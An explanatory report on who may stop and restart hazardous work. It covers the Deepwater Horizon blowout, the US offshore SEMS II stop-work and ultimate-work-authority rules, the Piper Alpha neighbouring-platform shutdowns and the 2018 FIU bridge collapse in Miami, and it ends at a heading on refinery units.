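The bridge crew could have shut down the engines, which can ignite gas. gCaptain's *CSB Animation Details Deepwater Horizon Blowout* lists among the official findings that they did not have this done after 20 alarms for the highest level of gas. The Coast Guard found that the detectors did not trigger the shutdown automatically and that nobody had trained the bridge crew on when to trigger it by hand. An immediate shutdown might have avoided or delayed the explosion around the engine rooms. The crew had also grown used to working around the safety systems, and routinely silenced some gas alarms so that false ones wouldn't wake people.

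After the explosions, the crew could still try to use the emergency disconnect system (EDS), which was meant to shut the well and detach the rig, cutting off the fire's fuel. The subsea supervisor, who looked after the equipment on the seabed, came to the bridge and told the captain, "I'm EDSing." The captain replied, "No, calm down. We're not EDSing." The supervisor went to the control panel anyway. BP's well site leader, who was standing beside it, told him that the crew had shut in the well, but then agreed that he should press the button. When he pressed it, the panel lights looked right, but there was no hydraulic power and the signal never left the panel.

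About five minutes later Harrell reached the bridge. The master asked him for permission to disconnect, received it and gave the order. The supervisor said he had already pressed the disconnect button.

The master asked because the rig had a divided command. Harrell, as offshore installation manager, was in charge while it was attached to a well, and the master was in charge when it was moving between locations or in an emergency. When the explosions began, the rig was both attached to a well and in an emergency, and nobody handed over command. The master also didn't know that he had the authority to disconnect. The Coast Guard's investigators traced the divided command to a "clerical error" in the rig's classification by the Marshall Islands, where it was registered. They wanted US rules to designate clearly who is in charge in both normal operation and emergencies. They also held that the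 Marshall Islands had failed to ensure the rig met its requirements. The head of the Coast Guard disagreed with that last finding, according to Winston & Strawn's *U.S. Coast Guard Issues its Final Action on the Deepwater Horizon Joint* (2011).

The importance of the exchange on the bridge is easy to overstate. The Coast Guard says only that the confusion may have affected the decision to disconnect. The supervisor pressed the disconnect button without the master's permission, and it didn't work. An attempt before the explosions might have had a better chance, but the bridge heard from the drill floor only moments before the first explosion. The divided command would have mattered more if the button had worked and the supervisor had waited for permission to press it.

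### What the investigators made of it

According to gCaptain, the joint investigation listed the crew's failure to stop work "after encountering multiple hazards and warnings" among the contributing causes. BP, Transocean and Halliburton each had a stop-work programme. But EHS Today's *Deepwater Horizon Joint Investigation Team Concludes BP, Transocean and Halliburton Violated Safety* reported that the panel also found no evidence that the crew knew of the multiple anomalies. These findings are hard to reconcile, because a crew can't stop work over a danger it doesn't know about. The crew may have met the warnings without recognising them, but that can't be the whole explanation, since BOEMRE's own panel describes them discussing the difference between the two pipes and explaining it away.

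The crew had already shown signs of being slow to recognise trouble. On 8 March it took about 30 minutes to notice a kick, and BP never investigated why. Petroleum News reported that the joint panel had evidence that Transocean's own people had questioned whether the crew was adequately prepared to identify hazards on its own.

The National Commission's team put more weight on management. It said that BP's and Transocean's people made the decision on the test as a group, and that their wish to agree had probably obscured who was responsible for what. Transocean argued that its men were tradesmen, not engineers, and that it was unreasonable to expect them to interpret such complex results. The Commission's team didn't accept this, because Transocean relied on the same men to recognise a kick while drilling, and the test amounts to lowering the pressure and watching for a kick.

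The Chemical Safety Board saw evidence of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs, and considered whether fatigue and distraction may also have played a part. The Commission's account is consistent with this: the crew assumed from the start that the cement was good, and kept testing and finding explanations until they had convinced themselves. Once they accepted the test as passed, they had less reason to expect a kick. Investigators of a 2009 North Sea blowout had already described a crew as "blinkered" by a successful negative pressure test.

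Money may have made people readier to accept a comforting explanation. The rig and the services around it cost BP roughly $1 million a day, or about $40,000 an hour. According to EHS Today, a contractor suggested an extra cleaning run before a measurement in the well on the day of the blowout. Guide responded that "we will never know if your million dollar flush run was needed" and asked how it would help BP lead its sector. The joint investigation's list of contributing causes included BP's decisions to save money or time without considering what might go wrong. Still, the crew hardly rushed the pressure test. They spent five hours on it and ran it again when the result bothered them. The hurry is easier to see afterwards, when they emptied tanks and prepared to clean them during the operation they were supposed to be monitoring.

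Fear of reprisal is another possible reason for not stopping. Transocean had commissioned a survey of safety culture on its rigs, and the reviewers visited the *Deepwater Horizon* in mid-March 2010. The National Commission's main report, *Deep Water* (2011), states that about 46% of the crew members surveyed felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The figure is worrying, but it measures what people thought about their colleagues and doesn't show that fear kept anyone quiet in the drill shack. The reviewers also warned that front-line crews might believe they knew all the hazards when they very likely did not, which fits the events of the evening of 20 April better.

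### Should someone simply have stopped?

It can be argued that someone should have used their stop-work authority, because several people had doubts and many company policies require only doubt. Winslow noticed the confusion, Lambert asked about the bladder effect, and Vidrine kept coming back to the 1,400 psi. Vidrine was BP's senior man in the room, so he had little to fear from the Transocean crew who found him funny.

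But those doubts did lead to much of what a stop-work procedure calls for. The group held off the next job, discussed the problem with experienced people and ran another test before carrying on. The review failed because the people who believed in the bladder effect also judged whether it was a good enough explanation, and they had no written standard to judge it by. Even if Vidrine had stopped the job for another hour, he could still have restarted it on the same theory.

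Agreeing in advance what counted as a pass would have helped more than reminding the crew that anyone could stop the work. The Commission's team recommended that a test procedure include the expected pressures and volumes, the criteria for passing and instructions for dealing with odd readings. If the procedure had required zero pressure on both pipes, Lambert could have pointed at the gauge instead of arguing physics with a toolpusher. A compulsory call to Houston before removing the mud would have brought in someone who hadn't spent the evening in the drill shack, provided that the caller reported the readings and not just his conclusion, as Vidrine seems to have done with Hafle. This crew already had the authority to stop work that a federal rule gave offshore crews in 2013.

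It would not have helped Kaluza, because he saw no reason to stop the work. A week after the blowout he was still defending the bladder effect and calling the test results "rock solid".

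## Who may stop and who may restart: the US offshore rule

The federal rule that gave offshore crews stop-work authority is part of the requirements for safety and environmental management systems, or SEMS. A SEMS is an operator's written programme for controlling hazards, covering areas such as training, maintenance, equipment changes and emergency plans. Every company that operates oil and gas facilities on the US Outer Continental Shelf, the offshore seabed under federal control, must have one.

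US offshore safety rules did not include stop-work authority until 2013. In 2009 the Minerals Management Service proposed to make four parts of RP 75 compulsory: hazards analysis, management of change, operating procedures and keeping equipment fit for use. It had traced most offshore accidents to these four, according to the Federal Register. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the agency required a complete SEMS in October 2010. The April 2013 rule, known as SEMS II, added stop-work authority, ultimate work authority and audits led by outsiders. Reuters Events' *Personnel to get stop-work authority under strengthened SEMS II* reported that BSEE's director, Jim Watson, wanted to promote a safety culture by "eliminating complacency". Operators had until June 2014 to comply with most of the rule.

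Sections 250.1930 and 250.1931 of Title 30 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which cover the two authorities, would fit on about a page, but much depends on small choices of wording.

### Stopping the job

Suppose a jack-up rig, which stands on the seabed on long legs, is drilling a well through the production platform next to it. A steward employed by the platform's catering company sees sparks from a grinder on the rig drifting towards a gas vent on the platform.

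Section 250.1930(a), as currently published on eCFR, requires the operator to give "all personnel" the responsibility and authority to stop work or decline an assigned task when an "imminent risk or danger" exists. This combines stop-work authority with a right to refuse. "Personnel" means the operator's employees and contracted workers. The definition has no exemption for catering or laundry workers, although another section exempts catering and laundry firms from the requirements for contractors. When a commenter raised the same issue about BSEE's hotline for unsafe conditions, BSEE answered that housekeeping staff can also witness an unsafe act. The steward should have the authority to stop the grinding for the same reason.

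The rule applies to the steward only through the operator, though. Several commenters wanted contractors to have their own SEMS and thought operators should not have to train contractors' employees in the operators' SEMS. BSEE replied that it was considering a separate requirement for contractors, but it left the duty with the operator. So the operator must make sure the steward knows he can stop work, while the catering company, which decides whether he keeps his job, needs no SEMS of its own.

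The rule defines imminent risk or danger as any condition, activity or practice that "could reasonably be expected to cause" death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. Environmental harm means harm to land, air, mineral deposits or the marine, coastal or human environment. A worker can therefore stop a job that endangers nobody, such as pumping through a hose that is leaking oil into the sea. BSEE's published discussion of stop-work authority records no objection to including the environment.

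Commenters objected that the trigger was too broad. They argued that most offshore operations carry some danger, which crews manage with barriers and controls, so the authority should apply only to unusual danger. They asked for the words "imminent and significant". BSEE refused because it is difficult to quantify whether a risk is significant. That is a fair answer, but the definition already requires environmental harm to be "significant" and gives no measure, so someone who sees a sheen of oil on the water still has to guess whether it is big enough.

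In the same answer, BSEE added that operators may decide which activities and risks their stop-work programmes need to address. This seems to conflict with the rule, which grants the authority whenever the danger exists and does not limit it to particular activities. An operator that relied on the answer to exclude routine crane lifts, for example, would have a weak defence.

The rule grants the authority when a danger "exists", not when a worker reasonably believes it does. If the platform's vent was closed all day, someone could argue that the steward had no authority to stop the grinding. The phrase "could reasonably be expected" helps him because he doesn't have to show that an explosion was certain. But the section doesn't expressly protect honest mistakes, and it promises freedom from reprisal without specifying how a worker can enforce that promise.

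Anyone told to stop work must comply immediately, and the person in charge of the work must make sure it stops in an orderly and safe way. When an abrupt halt would be dangerous, the sensible reading is that the crew must immediately start bringing the job to a safe state. BSEE also expects whoever calls a stop to discuss the problem with co-workers, supervisors or safety representatives. This expectation is in BSEE's explanation of the rule but not in the rule itself, and the discussion is not a condition of stopping.

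The remaining requirements are meant to remind people of their stop-work authority. Operators must cover it in orientation for new personnel, include it as a standard statement in every job safety analysis and review it at all meetings that focus on safety. BSEE limited the last requirement to such meetings after a commenter pointed out that many meetings begin with a brief safety item. A worker who signs several analyses a week will see the statement often but may stop reading it.

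### Approving the restart

Work may resume when the person with ultimate work authority determines that the danger "does not exist or no longer exists". The wording covers both a mistaken stop and a hazard that someone has fixed. The operator must record the decision to resume in writing as soon as practicable, which can be after work resumes.

A commenter argued that the task's immediate supervisor would often be better placed to make this decision. BSEE disagreed because the holder of ultimate work authority is responsible for safety and operations across the facility. In the grinder example, the foreman on the rig knows how far sparks fly but may not know when the platform will next vent gas.

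The written record could be valuable, but the rule doesn't require it to include the reason for the stop, evidence that the danger has gone or the agreement of the person who objected. The operator doesn't have to send it to BSEE either. The record-keeping rule for stop-work authority covers only training and reviews, so restart decisions seem to fall under the general requirement to keep SEMS records for six years.

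BSEE's paperwork estimate suggests it expected few formal stops. It allowed for 26 written restart decisions a year, at eight hours each. The crew of the *Petrobras 10000* took more than half that many time-outs in one night. BSEE's table also lists 130 operators, about 3,450 facilities and 284,700 job safety analyses a year, or about one restart for every 11,000 analyses. The 26 is an assumption, not a count, and BSEE may have forgotten to multiply it by the number of operators. But if a formal restart took eight hours of writing, people would have a strong incentive to call a stop a pause.

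### One person in charge

Section 250.1931 requires the operator to identify who has ultimate work authority. Several commenters preferred designating a position rather than a person because crews rotate. BSEE allows either, as long as only one individual holds the authority at any time. All personnel must know who that is, who is in charge of each job and when responsibility passes to someone else. BSEE suggested posting a notice somewhere accessible. A notice that names only a position would not be enough for a new worker who doesn't know who holds it that night.

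Commenters also pointed out that the proposed rule did not cover facilities working together, such as a jack-up over a platform. BSEE agreed and added a sentence requiring one person with authority over the entire operation. In the steward's case, that person can stop the venting as well as the grinding. The drilling industry was preparing a standard for bridging documents, and a commenter suggested using it to identify this person. BSEE thought this could work for mobile rigs if the operator included it in its SEMS.

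For unmanned platforms, a commenter wanted the person with ultimate work authority to be able to work from elsewhere, since crews may visit only during the day. BSEE insisted that the person be on site. About 2,450 of the roughly 3,450 facilities in its estimates were unmanned. On a small platform with a visiting crew of four, the person with ultimate work authority may well be the supervisor running the job. In that case, BSEE's reason for not leaving the restart decision to the immediate supervisor no longer applies.

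Mobile rigs are a harder case because the Coast Guard also regulates who commands them. A wide range of industry commenters worried about overlapping federal jurisdiction, and some feared that "unscrupulous" companies would use the boundaries between agencies to shrink their SEMS programmes. BSEE replied that agreements between agencies do not limit what a SEMS must cover, and it deleted a phrase that had tied some duties to activities "regulated under BSEE jurisdiction". But it did not settle whether a ship's master or a drilling manager should be in charge. Operators must take into account the Coast Guard's rules on the person in charge, and SEMS rules do not affect matters under the Coast Guard's jurisdiction.

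Who holds ultimate work authority as a rig changes state therefore depends partly on the operator's own SEMS document. SEMS rules apply to a mobile rig while it is attached to the seabed, so they don't cover one that is sailing between wells. Once the rig is moored or standing on its legs, the rules apply whether or not it is connected to a well, and connecting it does not by itself transfer ultimate work authority. A rig that holds its position with thrusters has no anchors, so its connection to the well presumably counts as the attachment. If command changes hands at any of these points, the operator's SEMS must make that clear and the crew must know about it. This would prevent the kind of divided command that existed on the *Deepwater Horizon*, provided that the operator notices the conflict before an emergency occurs.

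In an emergency, the person with ultimate work authority may take whatever action he judges most effective to deal with the danger, without waiting for approval from shore. Section 250.1931 doesn't provide for a deputy if he is injured or out of reach, but a separate section requires an emergency plan that assigns authority to qualified people on the facility. The operator has to make that plan consistent with Section 250.1931.

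### How BSEE checks compliance

An outside audit firm must lead an audit of each operator's SEMS within two years of the system's introduction and every three years after that. BSEE approves the bodies that accredit these firms, and the operator chooses and pays the firm. The lead auditor must have no affiliation with the operator, but the rest of the team may be the operator's own staff. BSEE first proposed a stricter separation, but relaxed it after commenters argued that outsiders might not know enough about a company's system to judge it.

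The operator sends BSEE its audit plan at least 30 days before the audit, and BSEE can change the list of facilities on it. The report is due within 60 days after the audit ends, along with a plan for correcting deficiencies that names the people responsible. BSEE estimated the cost at $60,000 for a large operator and $12,000 for a small one.

BSEE can also visit at random, ask people to demonstrate their procedures, and order an extra audit at the operator's expense. If the SEMS falls short, BSEE can issue an Incident of Noncompliance (a formal citation), impose civil penalties, or begin to disqualify the company from operating offshore. It has a separate power to shut in a facility, closing off production.

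The rule's weakness is how little an auditor can learn from the records. They show whether new arrivals were trained and whether the job analyses include the standard statement. A restart record shows that someone formally stopped a job, but a lack of restart records is as hard to interpret as a low count of stops. One commenter proposed an independent, anonymous survey of safety culture at least every three years, partly to find out whether stopping work had become part of how people actually worked. BSEE saw value in the idea but deferred it. Such a survey could have revealed problems that don't appear in records. The survey of Transocean's rigs, for example, found fear of reprisal weeks before the blowout.

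Operators must send their audit reports to BSEE, but the SEMS rules don't require anyone to publish them. Accident investigations show the public more about how the two authorities are used. The Black Elk fire happened before stop-work programmes were compulsory. The death on the *Petrobras 10000* happened more than three years after the SEMS II deadline, and nobody stopped that job in time either. These cases are a biased sample, because investigators rarely write about jobs that someone stopped before an accident.

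### Changes in 2025 and 2026

BSEE has not amended either section since April 2013, according to the text on eCFR as of 14 August 2026. *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026), a BSEE final rule that updated references to industry standards, changed neighbouring sections when it took effect on 10 August. Compared with eCFR's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)* (2024), the SEMS definitions and general requirements differ only in how they cite those standards.

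A larger revision may follow. BSEE's *Regulatory Agenda* (2025) lists a planned proposal called SEMS III, which would adopt the 2019 edition of RP 75, address cybersecurity and update the audit requirements. Its description doesn't mention stop-work or ultimate work authority. Since the 2019 edition has no separate element for stop-work authority, the duty would still come from the federal regulation. The same agenda includes a proposal to make all future offshore regulations expire after five years unless the Interior Department extends them. If adopted, that proposal could also cause SEMS III's additions to lapse.

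In August 2026, BSEE and the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) proposed loosening some requirements for Arctic exploratory drilling (BSEE and BOEM, 2026). The proposal's summary covers monitoring of blowout preventers, cranes on artificial islands and suspensions of operations, among other things, but not who can stop or restart a job.

### Danger that builds slowly

It is unclear whether section 250.1930 lets a technician stop production if he finds that corrosion has thinned a gas pipe but thinks the pipe might last another six months. The definition of imminent risk or danger contains no time limit, and a thinning gas pipe could reasonably be expected to kill someone eventually, so on a literal reading he can stop production today. But "imminent" ordinarily means about to happen, and BSEE's explanation of the rule also refers to an "immediate" danger. The technician is more likely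 to go by the ordinary meaning than to look up the definition.

A high threshold is defensible because slow problems leave time for an engineer to examine them, and because almost anyone could halt almost anything offshore if any long-term risk justified a stop. Other parts of the SEMS rules require the operator to correct deficiencies outside the manufacturer's recommended limits before using the equipment again, so the pipe may have to come out of service whether or not the technician is allowed to stop work. He can also report it to BSEE without knowing whether it breaks a rule.

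These safeguards depend on someone else using the time well. If the engineer postpones the repair each month, the danger grows without becoming imminent on any particular day. The same problem can arise within hours. The *Deepwater Horizon* crew accepted the bad pressure test nearly two hours before the first explosion, when nothing on deck looked like an emergency. A company can set a lower threshold, such as doubt, because the federal rule is a minimum. But a worker who stops a job on that basis may have to rely on the company's promise instead of the federal one.

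### Who gains from restarting

The operator usually wants the work to continue, and it designates the person who approves the restart. If that person works for the drilling contractor, their employer wants to keep the operator as a customer. Whoever the employer is, the person may later have to explain a delay to someone who was not there.

He also has good reason to be careful, because he is on board and could die in the same explosion as the crew. He is less tied to the schedule of a single job than its foreman, at least on a large facility, and he can see how different jobs interact. Bringing in an independent approver could take hours or days offshore. If every stop meant waiting that long, workers might hesitate even more to stop work.

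Still, BSEE required more checks elsewhere, including two levels of approval for a job safety analysis, because they provide "an extra level of safety", and a lead auditor with no ties to the operator. But a restart after someone has reported a deadly danger needs the approval of only one person, whom the operator chose. The rule could require that person to write down what had changed and get a second signature, perhaps from the worker who called the stop. That would take minutes and make it harder to restart work on a theory that nobody had checked.

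If the steward still thinks the sparks are dangerous after the restart, the section does not prevent him from calling another stop, but the same person would decide again whether work resumes. The steward can also call BSEE's hotline anonymously, but the grinding can continue while BSEE looks into it.

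## When several organisations could stop: Piper Alpha and the Florida bridge collapse

A drilling rig and the platform it stands over can share one person with ultimate work authority. That is harder to arrange when installations are miles apart and different companies run them, even if trouble on one can kill people on another. On the night of 6 July 1988, Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen, exploded and burned. Two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil for an hour or more into a pipeline they shared with Piper Alpha. The disaster killed 167 people, the most in the history of the offshore industry.

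In March 2018 a new footbridge at Florida International University (FIU) in Miami fell onto a busy road and killed six people. Five organisations knew it was cracking, and none of them closed the road.

### Four platforms on the same pipes

Occidental operated the Piper Alpha and Claymore platforms. Texaco ran a third platform, Tartan, and Total ran MCP-01, which compressed gas on its way to Scotland, according to *Loss Prevention Bulletin 261* from IChemE, the British chemical engineers' institution.

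Piper sent its oil through a 128-mile pipeline to a terminal in Orkney. Claymore's oil joined that pipeline about 20 miles from Piper, and Tartan's oil reached it through Claymore. Piper also had three gas pipelines. One brought gas from Tartan to Piper, the second carried that gas on to MCP-01, and the third supplied Claymore. The Claymore pipeline was under high pressure on the night of the fire because Occidental had packed it with gas to about 1,000 psi a few days earlier (Sylvester-Evans, 1990, *Piper Alpha Lessons for Life Cycle Safety Management*).

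The accident began with a maintenance job. Piper had two pumps for condensate, a light liquid that separates from gas. The day shift had taken one out of service, removed its pressure relief valve and fitted a cover that was not leak-tight. When the other pump failed at about 9:45 p.m., the night shift started the first one without knowing that the valve was missing. The permits for suspended jobs were in the safety office instead of the control room, and staff filed them by trade rather than location, so a supervisor could not quickly see which equipment was out of use. Gas escaped and exploded at about 10 p.m. Most of the equipment sank and many key witnesses died, so this sequence is the public inquiry's best reconstruction.

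The explosion wrecked the control room and the main power supply, and an oil fire started at once. Piper kept its diesel fire pumps on manual control while divers were in the water, and nobody managed to start them by hand.

The burning oil came partly from Piper's own equipment and partly from a leak in the main oil pipeline. As long as the neighbouring platforms, Claymore and Tartan, pumped oil into that pipeline, they maintained pressure that could push oil back towards the leak. The flames heated the risers that connected the gas pipelines to Piper. The neighbouring platforms could not have emptied the gas pipelines in time, and a 1986 report for Occidental had warned that emptying them would take hours. But they could have stopped pumping oil, which might have kept the first riser intact for longer.

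### An hour on Claymore

Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in 1990. The Norwegian researchers Rosness, Mostue and colleagues (2011) used his report to reconstruct events on Claymore in *Rammebetingelser som bakenforliggende faktorer for ulykker*. S. B. Sandlin was Claymore's offshore installation manager, and Davidson, his operations superintendent, was responsible for production. They could not see Piper at first, and their best information came by radio from the *Tharos*, a firefighting vessel about 550 metres from Piper.

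| Time (p.m.) | Piper Alpha | Claymore |
|---|---|---|
| About 10:00 | First explosion, followed by an oil fire | Sandlin hears of a mayday; he and Davidson try to phone Piper and fail |
| 10:04 to 10:08 | Radio room sends three maydays | After the second, Sandlin sends his standby vessel and phones his superior ashore |
| About 10:15 | Fire on the west side, black smoke over the helideck | Davidson asks to shut down the main oil line; Sandlin keeps producing |
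| 10:20 | Tartan gas riser bursts | Phones fail; Davidson raises a shutdown again |
| 10:30 | Fire spreading, people in the water | Davidson raises it a third time; Sandlin keeps producing |
| 10:50 | MCP-01 gas riser bursts | Sandlin reaches shore by satellite at about this time; Davidson shouts to him to ask about a shutdown |
| 11:00 to 11:10 | Fire continues | Crew shuts down oil production gradually |
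| 11:20 | Claymore gas riser bursts | Oil production has already stopped |

By the time Davidson first asked, the men on Claymore knew that Piper had stopped producing. Davidson was afraid that the heat would release oil from the pipeline into the fire. Sandlin saw that the pressure in the pipelines was steady and carried on. The steady pressure was weak reassurance because the oil pipeline held about 70,000 tonnes and two platforms were still feeding it, so a leak big enough to sustain a fire might hardly have changed the reading. At 10:30 Sandlin still thought that Piper's fire pumps could control the blaze, although he had not managed to speak to anyone there.

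Sandlin then spent several minutes trying to reach Occidental's emergency centre by satellite. A fault on Piper could cut off the other platforms' phones. Occidental's telecommunications manager knew this, but Davidson and senior people ashore did not.

The people on the call gave different accounts of it. Sandlin testified that he deliberately consulted nobody, because the decision was his. He said he was exchanging information with J. L. MacAllan, Occidental's production and pipeline manager, and decided to shut down when Davidson shouted that things on Piper had become much worse. MacAllan testified that he asked about production, learned that Claymore was still connected, and ordered Sandlin to stop. Sandlin seemed to Davidson to be asking for instructions. Cullen concluded that the shutdown resulted directly from MacAllan's order.

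Even then, the crew took about ten minutes to stop the flow. An emergency shutdown would have stopped it immediately, but they chose a gradual shutdown to avoid problems with Claymore's compressors.

Tartan's manager had also learned of the explosion before 10:20 and kept producing. MacAllan told Sandlin to radio Tartan and ask for a shutdown. He contacted Texaco himself about depressurising Tartan's gas pipeline. According to Rosness and colleagues, Tartan began to shut down sometime between 10:55 and 11:23 p.m. and closed its main export valve at 11:52, more than an hour and a half after its riser had burst on Piper.

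### Waiting for Piper to ask

Occidental's emergency manual for the pipelines allowed Sandlin to stop production on his own initiative. He told the inquiry that his subordinates could have done so too, so Davidson may have had the power he kept asking Sandlin to use. But once Sandlin had said no, Davidson would have had to overrule his own manager in an emergency, which is a much bigger step than stopping a job before anyone has objected.

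The same manual gave Sandlin a reason to wait, because a platform that had a serious accident was supposed to start the shutdown of the whole system and tell the others what to do. Sandlin said he would have stopped if Piper had asked. He was also influenced by a serious accident on Piper in 1984, after which Piper's manager had not asked Claymore to shut down. In 1988, however, the first explosion had destroyed the control room from which Piper would have made the request, so its silence could have meant either that the crew was coping or that nobody was able to call.

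Bryce, Sandlin's immediate superior on shore, did not order him to stop either. They spoke twice, first over a crowded and confusing radio channel and again about 40 minutes later, when both knew the situation was serious. Someone in Bryce's position could reasonably think that Sandlin, being offshore, knew more, while Sandlin could take the lack of an order as agreement.

Cullen found that Sandlin had been reluctant to take responsibility for shutting down oil production. Cullen thought the Tartan riser would probably have lasted longer if the other platforms had stopped producing oil before 10:20. He was less sure that a shutdown after that would have delayed the later ruptures, because gas from the Tartan riser was by then feeding the fire.

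The timing limits how much anyone can blame on Sandlin's refusals. If he had agreed to Davidson's first request at about 10:15 and ordered a gradual shutdown, production would have stopped at about 10:25, after the riser had burst. An emergency shutdown would have stopped it a few minutes before the burst, but Tartan would still have been pumping. To gain much time, both platforms would have had to stop at the first mayday, when their managers knew almost nothing about the fire. A standing rule to stop oil production whenever a connected platform sends a mayday would have suited that situation better than relying on their judgement.

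Sandlin's best defence was that he lacked information. He could not see Piper or phone it, the system that displayed readings from other platforms had failed, and his operators had to write down pressures from the gauges. But Davidson knew much the same and wanted to stop at 10:15, so missing information cannot be the whole explanation. Cullen attributed much of the indecision to poor preparation. Neither the managers offshore nor those above them had trained for an accident that disabled an entire platform, and the emergency procedures seemed to be based on the platforms always being able to contact one another. He thought regular exercises would have prevented many of the misunderstandings and delays on Claymore and Tartan. Occidental therefore shares the blame with Sandlin.

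### What Cullen recommended

The energy secretary, John Wakeham, published the report on 12 November 1990 (Hansard, 1990). It made 106 recommendations after a 13-month inquiry (Vielvoye, 1990). Seven dealt with permits to work and included locking and tagging isolated valves, which could have stopped the night shift from starting the pump. Cullen also recommended that operators consider command ability when choosing installation managers, and give those managers regular practice in making emergency decisions.

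The recommendations with the widest effect changed how Britain regulated the industry. The Department of Energy had been responsible for both oil production and offshore safety, and its inspectors had visited Piper in June 1987 and June 1988 without noticing several obvious faults. The Health and Safety Executive, which had no responsibility for production, took over offshore safety. From 1992, operators had to prepare a safety case for each installation, a document that identifies its major hazards and explains how the operator controls them. Britain had already introduced elected safety representatives offshore in 1989.

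A safety case should force an operator to think about a fire before it happens. But each one covers a single installation, so it would help in a disaster like Piper Alpha only if the operator also considered neighbouring installations' pipelines and agreed with their operators when each installation would shut down.

### The cracks in Miami

The Florida bridge had no explosion and no broken phones, and the people responsible for it had weeks to look at the problem.

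FIU was paying for a concrete footbridge over Southwest 8th Street, an eight-lane road beside its campus. It hired Munilla Construction Management (MCM) to design and build the bridge, and MCM hired FIGG Bridge Engineers as the designer. Another engineering firm, Louis Berger, checked FIGG's design. Bolton, Perez and Associates inspected the construction for the university. The Florida Department of Transportation (FDOT) was responsible for the road and had some oversight of the project.

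The builders cast the 174-foot main span beside the road to keep the road closure short. Cracks appeared in February 2018 when they removed the temporary supports. The worst were at the north end, where a diagonal strut, member 11, met the walkway. On 10 March the builders moved the span into place over the road and then released the tension in steel rods inside member 11. The cracks grew. Equipment World's *NTSB* (2019) includes a photograph MCM took of one of the cracks on 13 March.

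That same day FIGG's lead engineer left a voicemail for an FDOT employee. He said that the cracking would need repair but that FIGG saw no safety problem. The employee was away from the office and did not hear the message until 16 March, the day after the collapse.

On the morning of 15 March, FIGG's engineers looked at the cracks and then gave a presentation to MCM, the inspectors, the university and a representative of FDOT. They could not reproduce the cracking in their calculations, but they told the others that the span over the road was safe. They planned to retighten the rods in member 11. The cracks had grown after workers loosened those rods, so retightening them seemed like a return to an earlier, safer state.

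A crew was doing this at about 1:46 p.m. when the connection at the north end failed and the span fell onto the traffic. Two lanes beneath that end were closed, but the other six were open. One bridge worker and five people in vehicles died, and ten more people were injured.

### Five parties and an open road

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, found that FIGG had miscalculated both the load on the connection and its strength. It also faulted Louis Berger, whose review missed the errors. Construction Business Owner (2019) reported that FIGG was also criticised for its engineer's failure to see what the cracks meant and for not obtaining an independent review of its plan to deal with them.

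The NTSB's *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street, Miami, Florida, March 15, 2018* (2019) treated the open road as a separate failure. It concluded that FIGG, MCM, Bolton Perez, FIU and FDOT each contributed to the severity of the outcome by failing to stop work on the bridge when the cracking reached unacceptable levels and to act to close the road. Stopping work could not have corrected FIGG's calculations, but closing the road would have saved the people in the cars even if the bridge had still fallen. An earlier shutdown on Claymore, by contrast, might only have delayed the first riser's failure.

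Ayub (2019) reached a similar view in *Investigation of March 15, 2018 Pedestrian Bridge Collapse at Florida International University*, written for the workplace regulator OSHA. Ayub argued that FIGG's engineer should have had the road closed and the span propped up as soon as he saw the cracks, and also criticised MCM and Bolton Perez, which knew the cracks were growing and did not press for either step.

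Everyone except FIGG could say that they had relied on the designer. This defence is stronger than Sandlin's in one respect, because no expert had told him that Piper was under control, while the people at the Miami meeting had just heard from the firm that understood the structure best. A university administrator could not be expected to redo an engineer's calculations during a meeting. FDOT went further the day after the collapse, saying that the university's design and construction team was solely responsible for identifying safety problems and that nobody on the team had told it of any danger to life.

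The NTSB did not accept this as an excuse. All the parties had seen or received evidence that the cracks were large and growing, and some of them were engineers. They did not need to know why the concrete was cracking to see that people should not be underneath it. They should also have given FIGG's assurance less weight, because FIGG was judging its own design and admitted that it could not explain the damage. The *Deepwater Horizon* crew had made a similar mistake with the bladder effect.

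### Who would have paid for a stop

Stopping production on Claymore would have meant some lost output for Occidental and perhaps trouble with the compressors. Sandlin risked having to explain a needless shutdown, but the people who would suffer if he waited too long were out of sight on another platform, Piper.

In Miami, the disadvantages of stopping and the dangers of continuing were spread among more people. Closing the road would have held up thousands of drivers and brought complaints to FDOT. MCM would have lost time, the university would have been embarrassed by its new bridge, and FIGG would have cast doubt on its own work. The drivers had the most to lose, but nobody had told them about the cracks or asked them to the meeting. Closing the road was clearly possible, since the builders had arranged a closure five days earlier to move the bridge. That closure was part of the plan, but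 on 15 March somebody would have had to propose one against the designer's advice.

In both cases, each party had someone else to wait for. Sandlin could wait for Piper or for Aberdeen, and Tartan's manager could wait for Texaco. FDOT expected the university's team to report any danger, and the team expected FIGG to recognise it. Psychologists have studied this kind of waiting in experiments, but here written procedures and professional roles also supported it, so it would be unfair to put it down to timidity alone.

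Giving all the authority to a single party would not have solved the problem. Occidental's procedures already gave the lead to the platform in trouble, and the explosion destroyed its control room. In Miami the obvious candidate was FIGG, which would have kept the road open. It helps to have several parties who can stop if one of them sees what the others missed, as Davidson did, but he had to persuade Sandlin first. The organisations in Miami did not need FIGG's consent to raise the alarm, yet they acted as though its opinion was final.

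### Agreeing on the trigger

The NTSB made 11 recommendations, five of them to FDOT, according to AASHTO Journal's *NTSB*. WLRN's *After FIU Bridge Collapse, Feds Say FDOT Needs To Close Roads* (2019) reports the one most relevant to stopping work. The NTSB wanted FDOT's agreements with local bodies to require immediate action when anyone first detects structural cracks in a bridge under construction. The design engineer, inspector, builder or owner would have to clear workers off the bridge, close the road below and support the bridge's full weight before letting anyone back.

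This is far better than asking people in a meeting whether they are concerned. The road closes before the engineers have found the cause, and a designer who believes the bridge is sound can argue that while the road is closed. The drawback is that some roads will close because of harmless cracks.

It has two weak points. Concrete often develops small cracks, so somebody must still decide which ones are "structural", and FIGG might have said that these were not. A measurable limit on crack width or growth would leave less to argue about. Listing four responsible parties could also recreate the original problem if each assumes that another has already called for the closure. *Florida International University Pedestrian Bridge Collapse*, a commentary on the NTSB's work by a committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers, stresses the need to define complex roles and responsibilities. For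 a road closure, that could mean requiring the inspector to call for it, while leaving the other three free to do so first.

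## Stopping a refinery unit: Texas City, Richmond and California's rule

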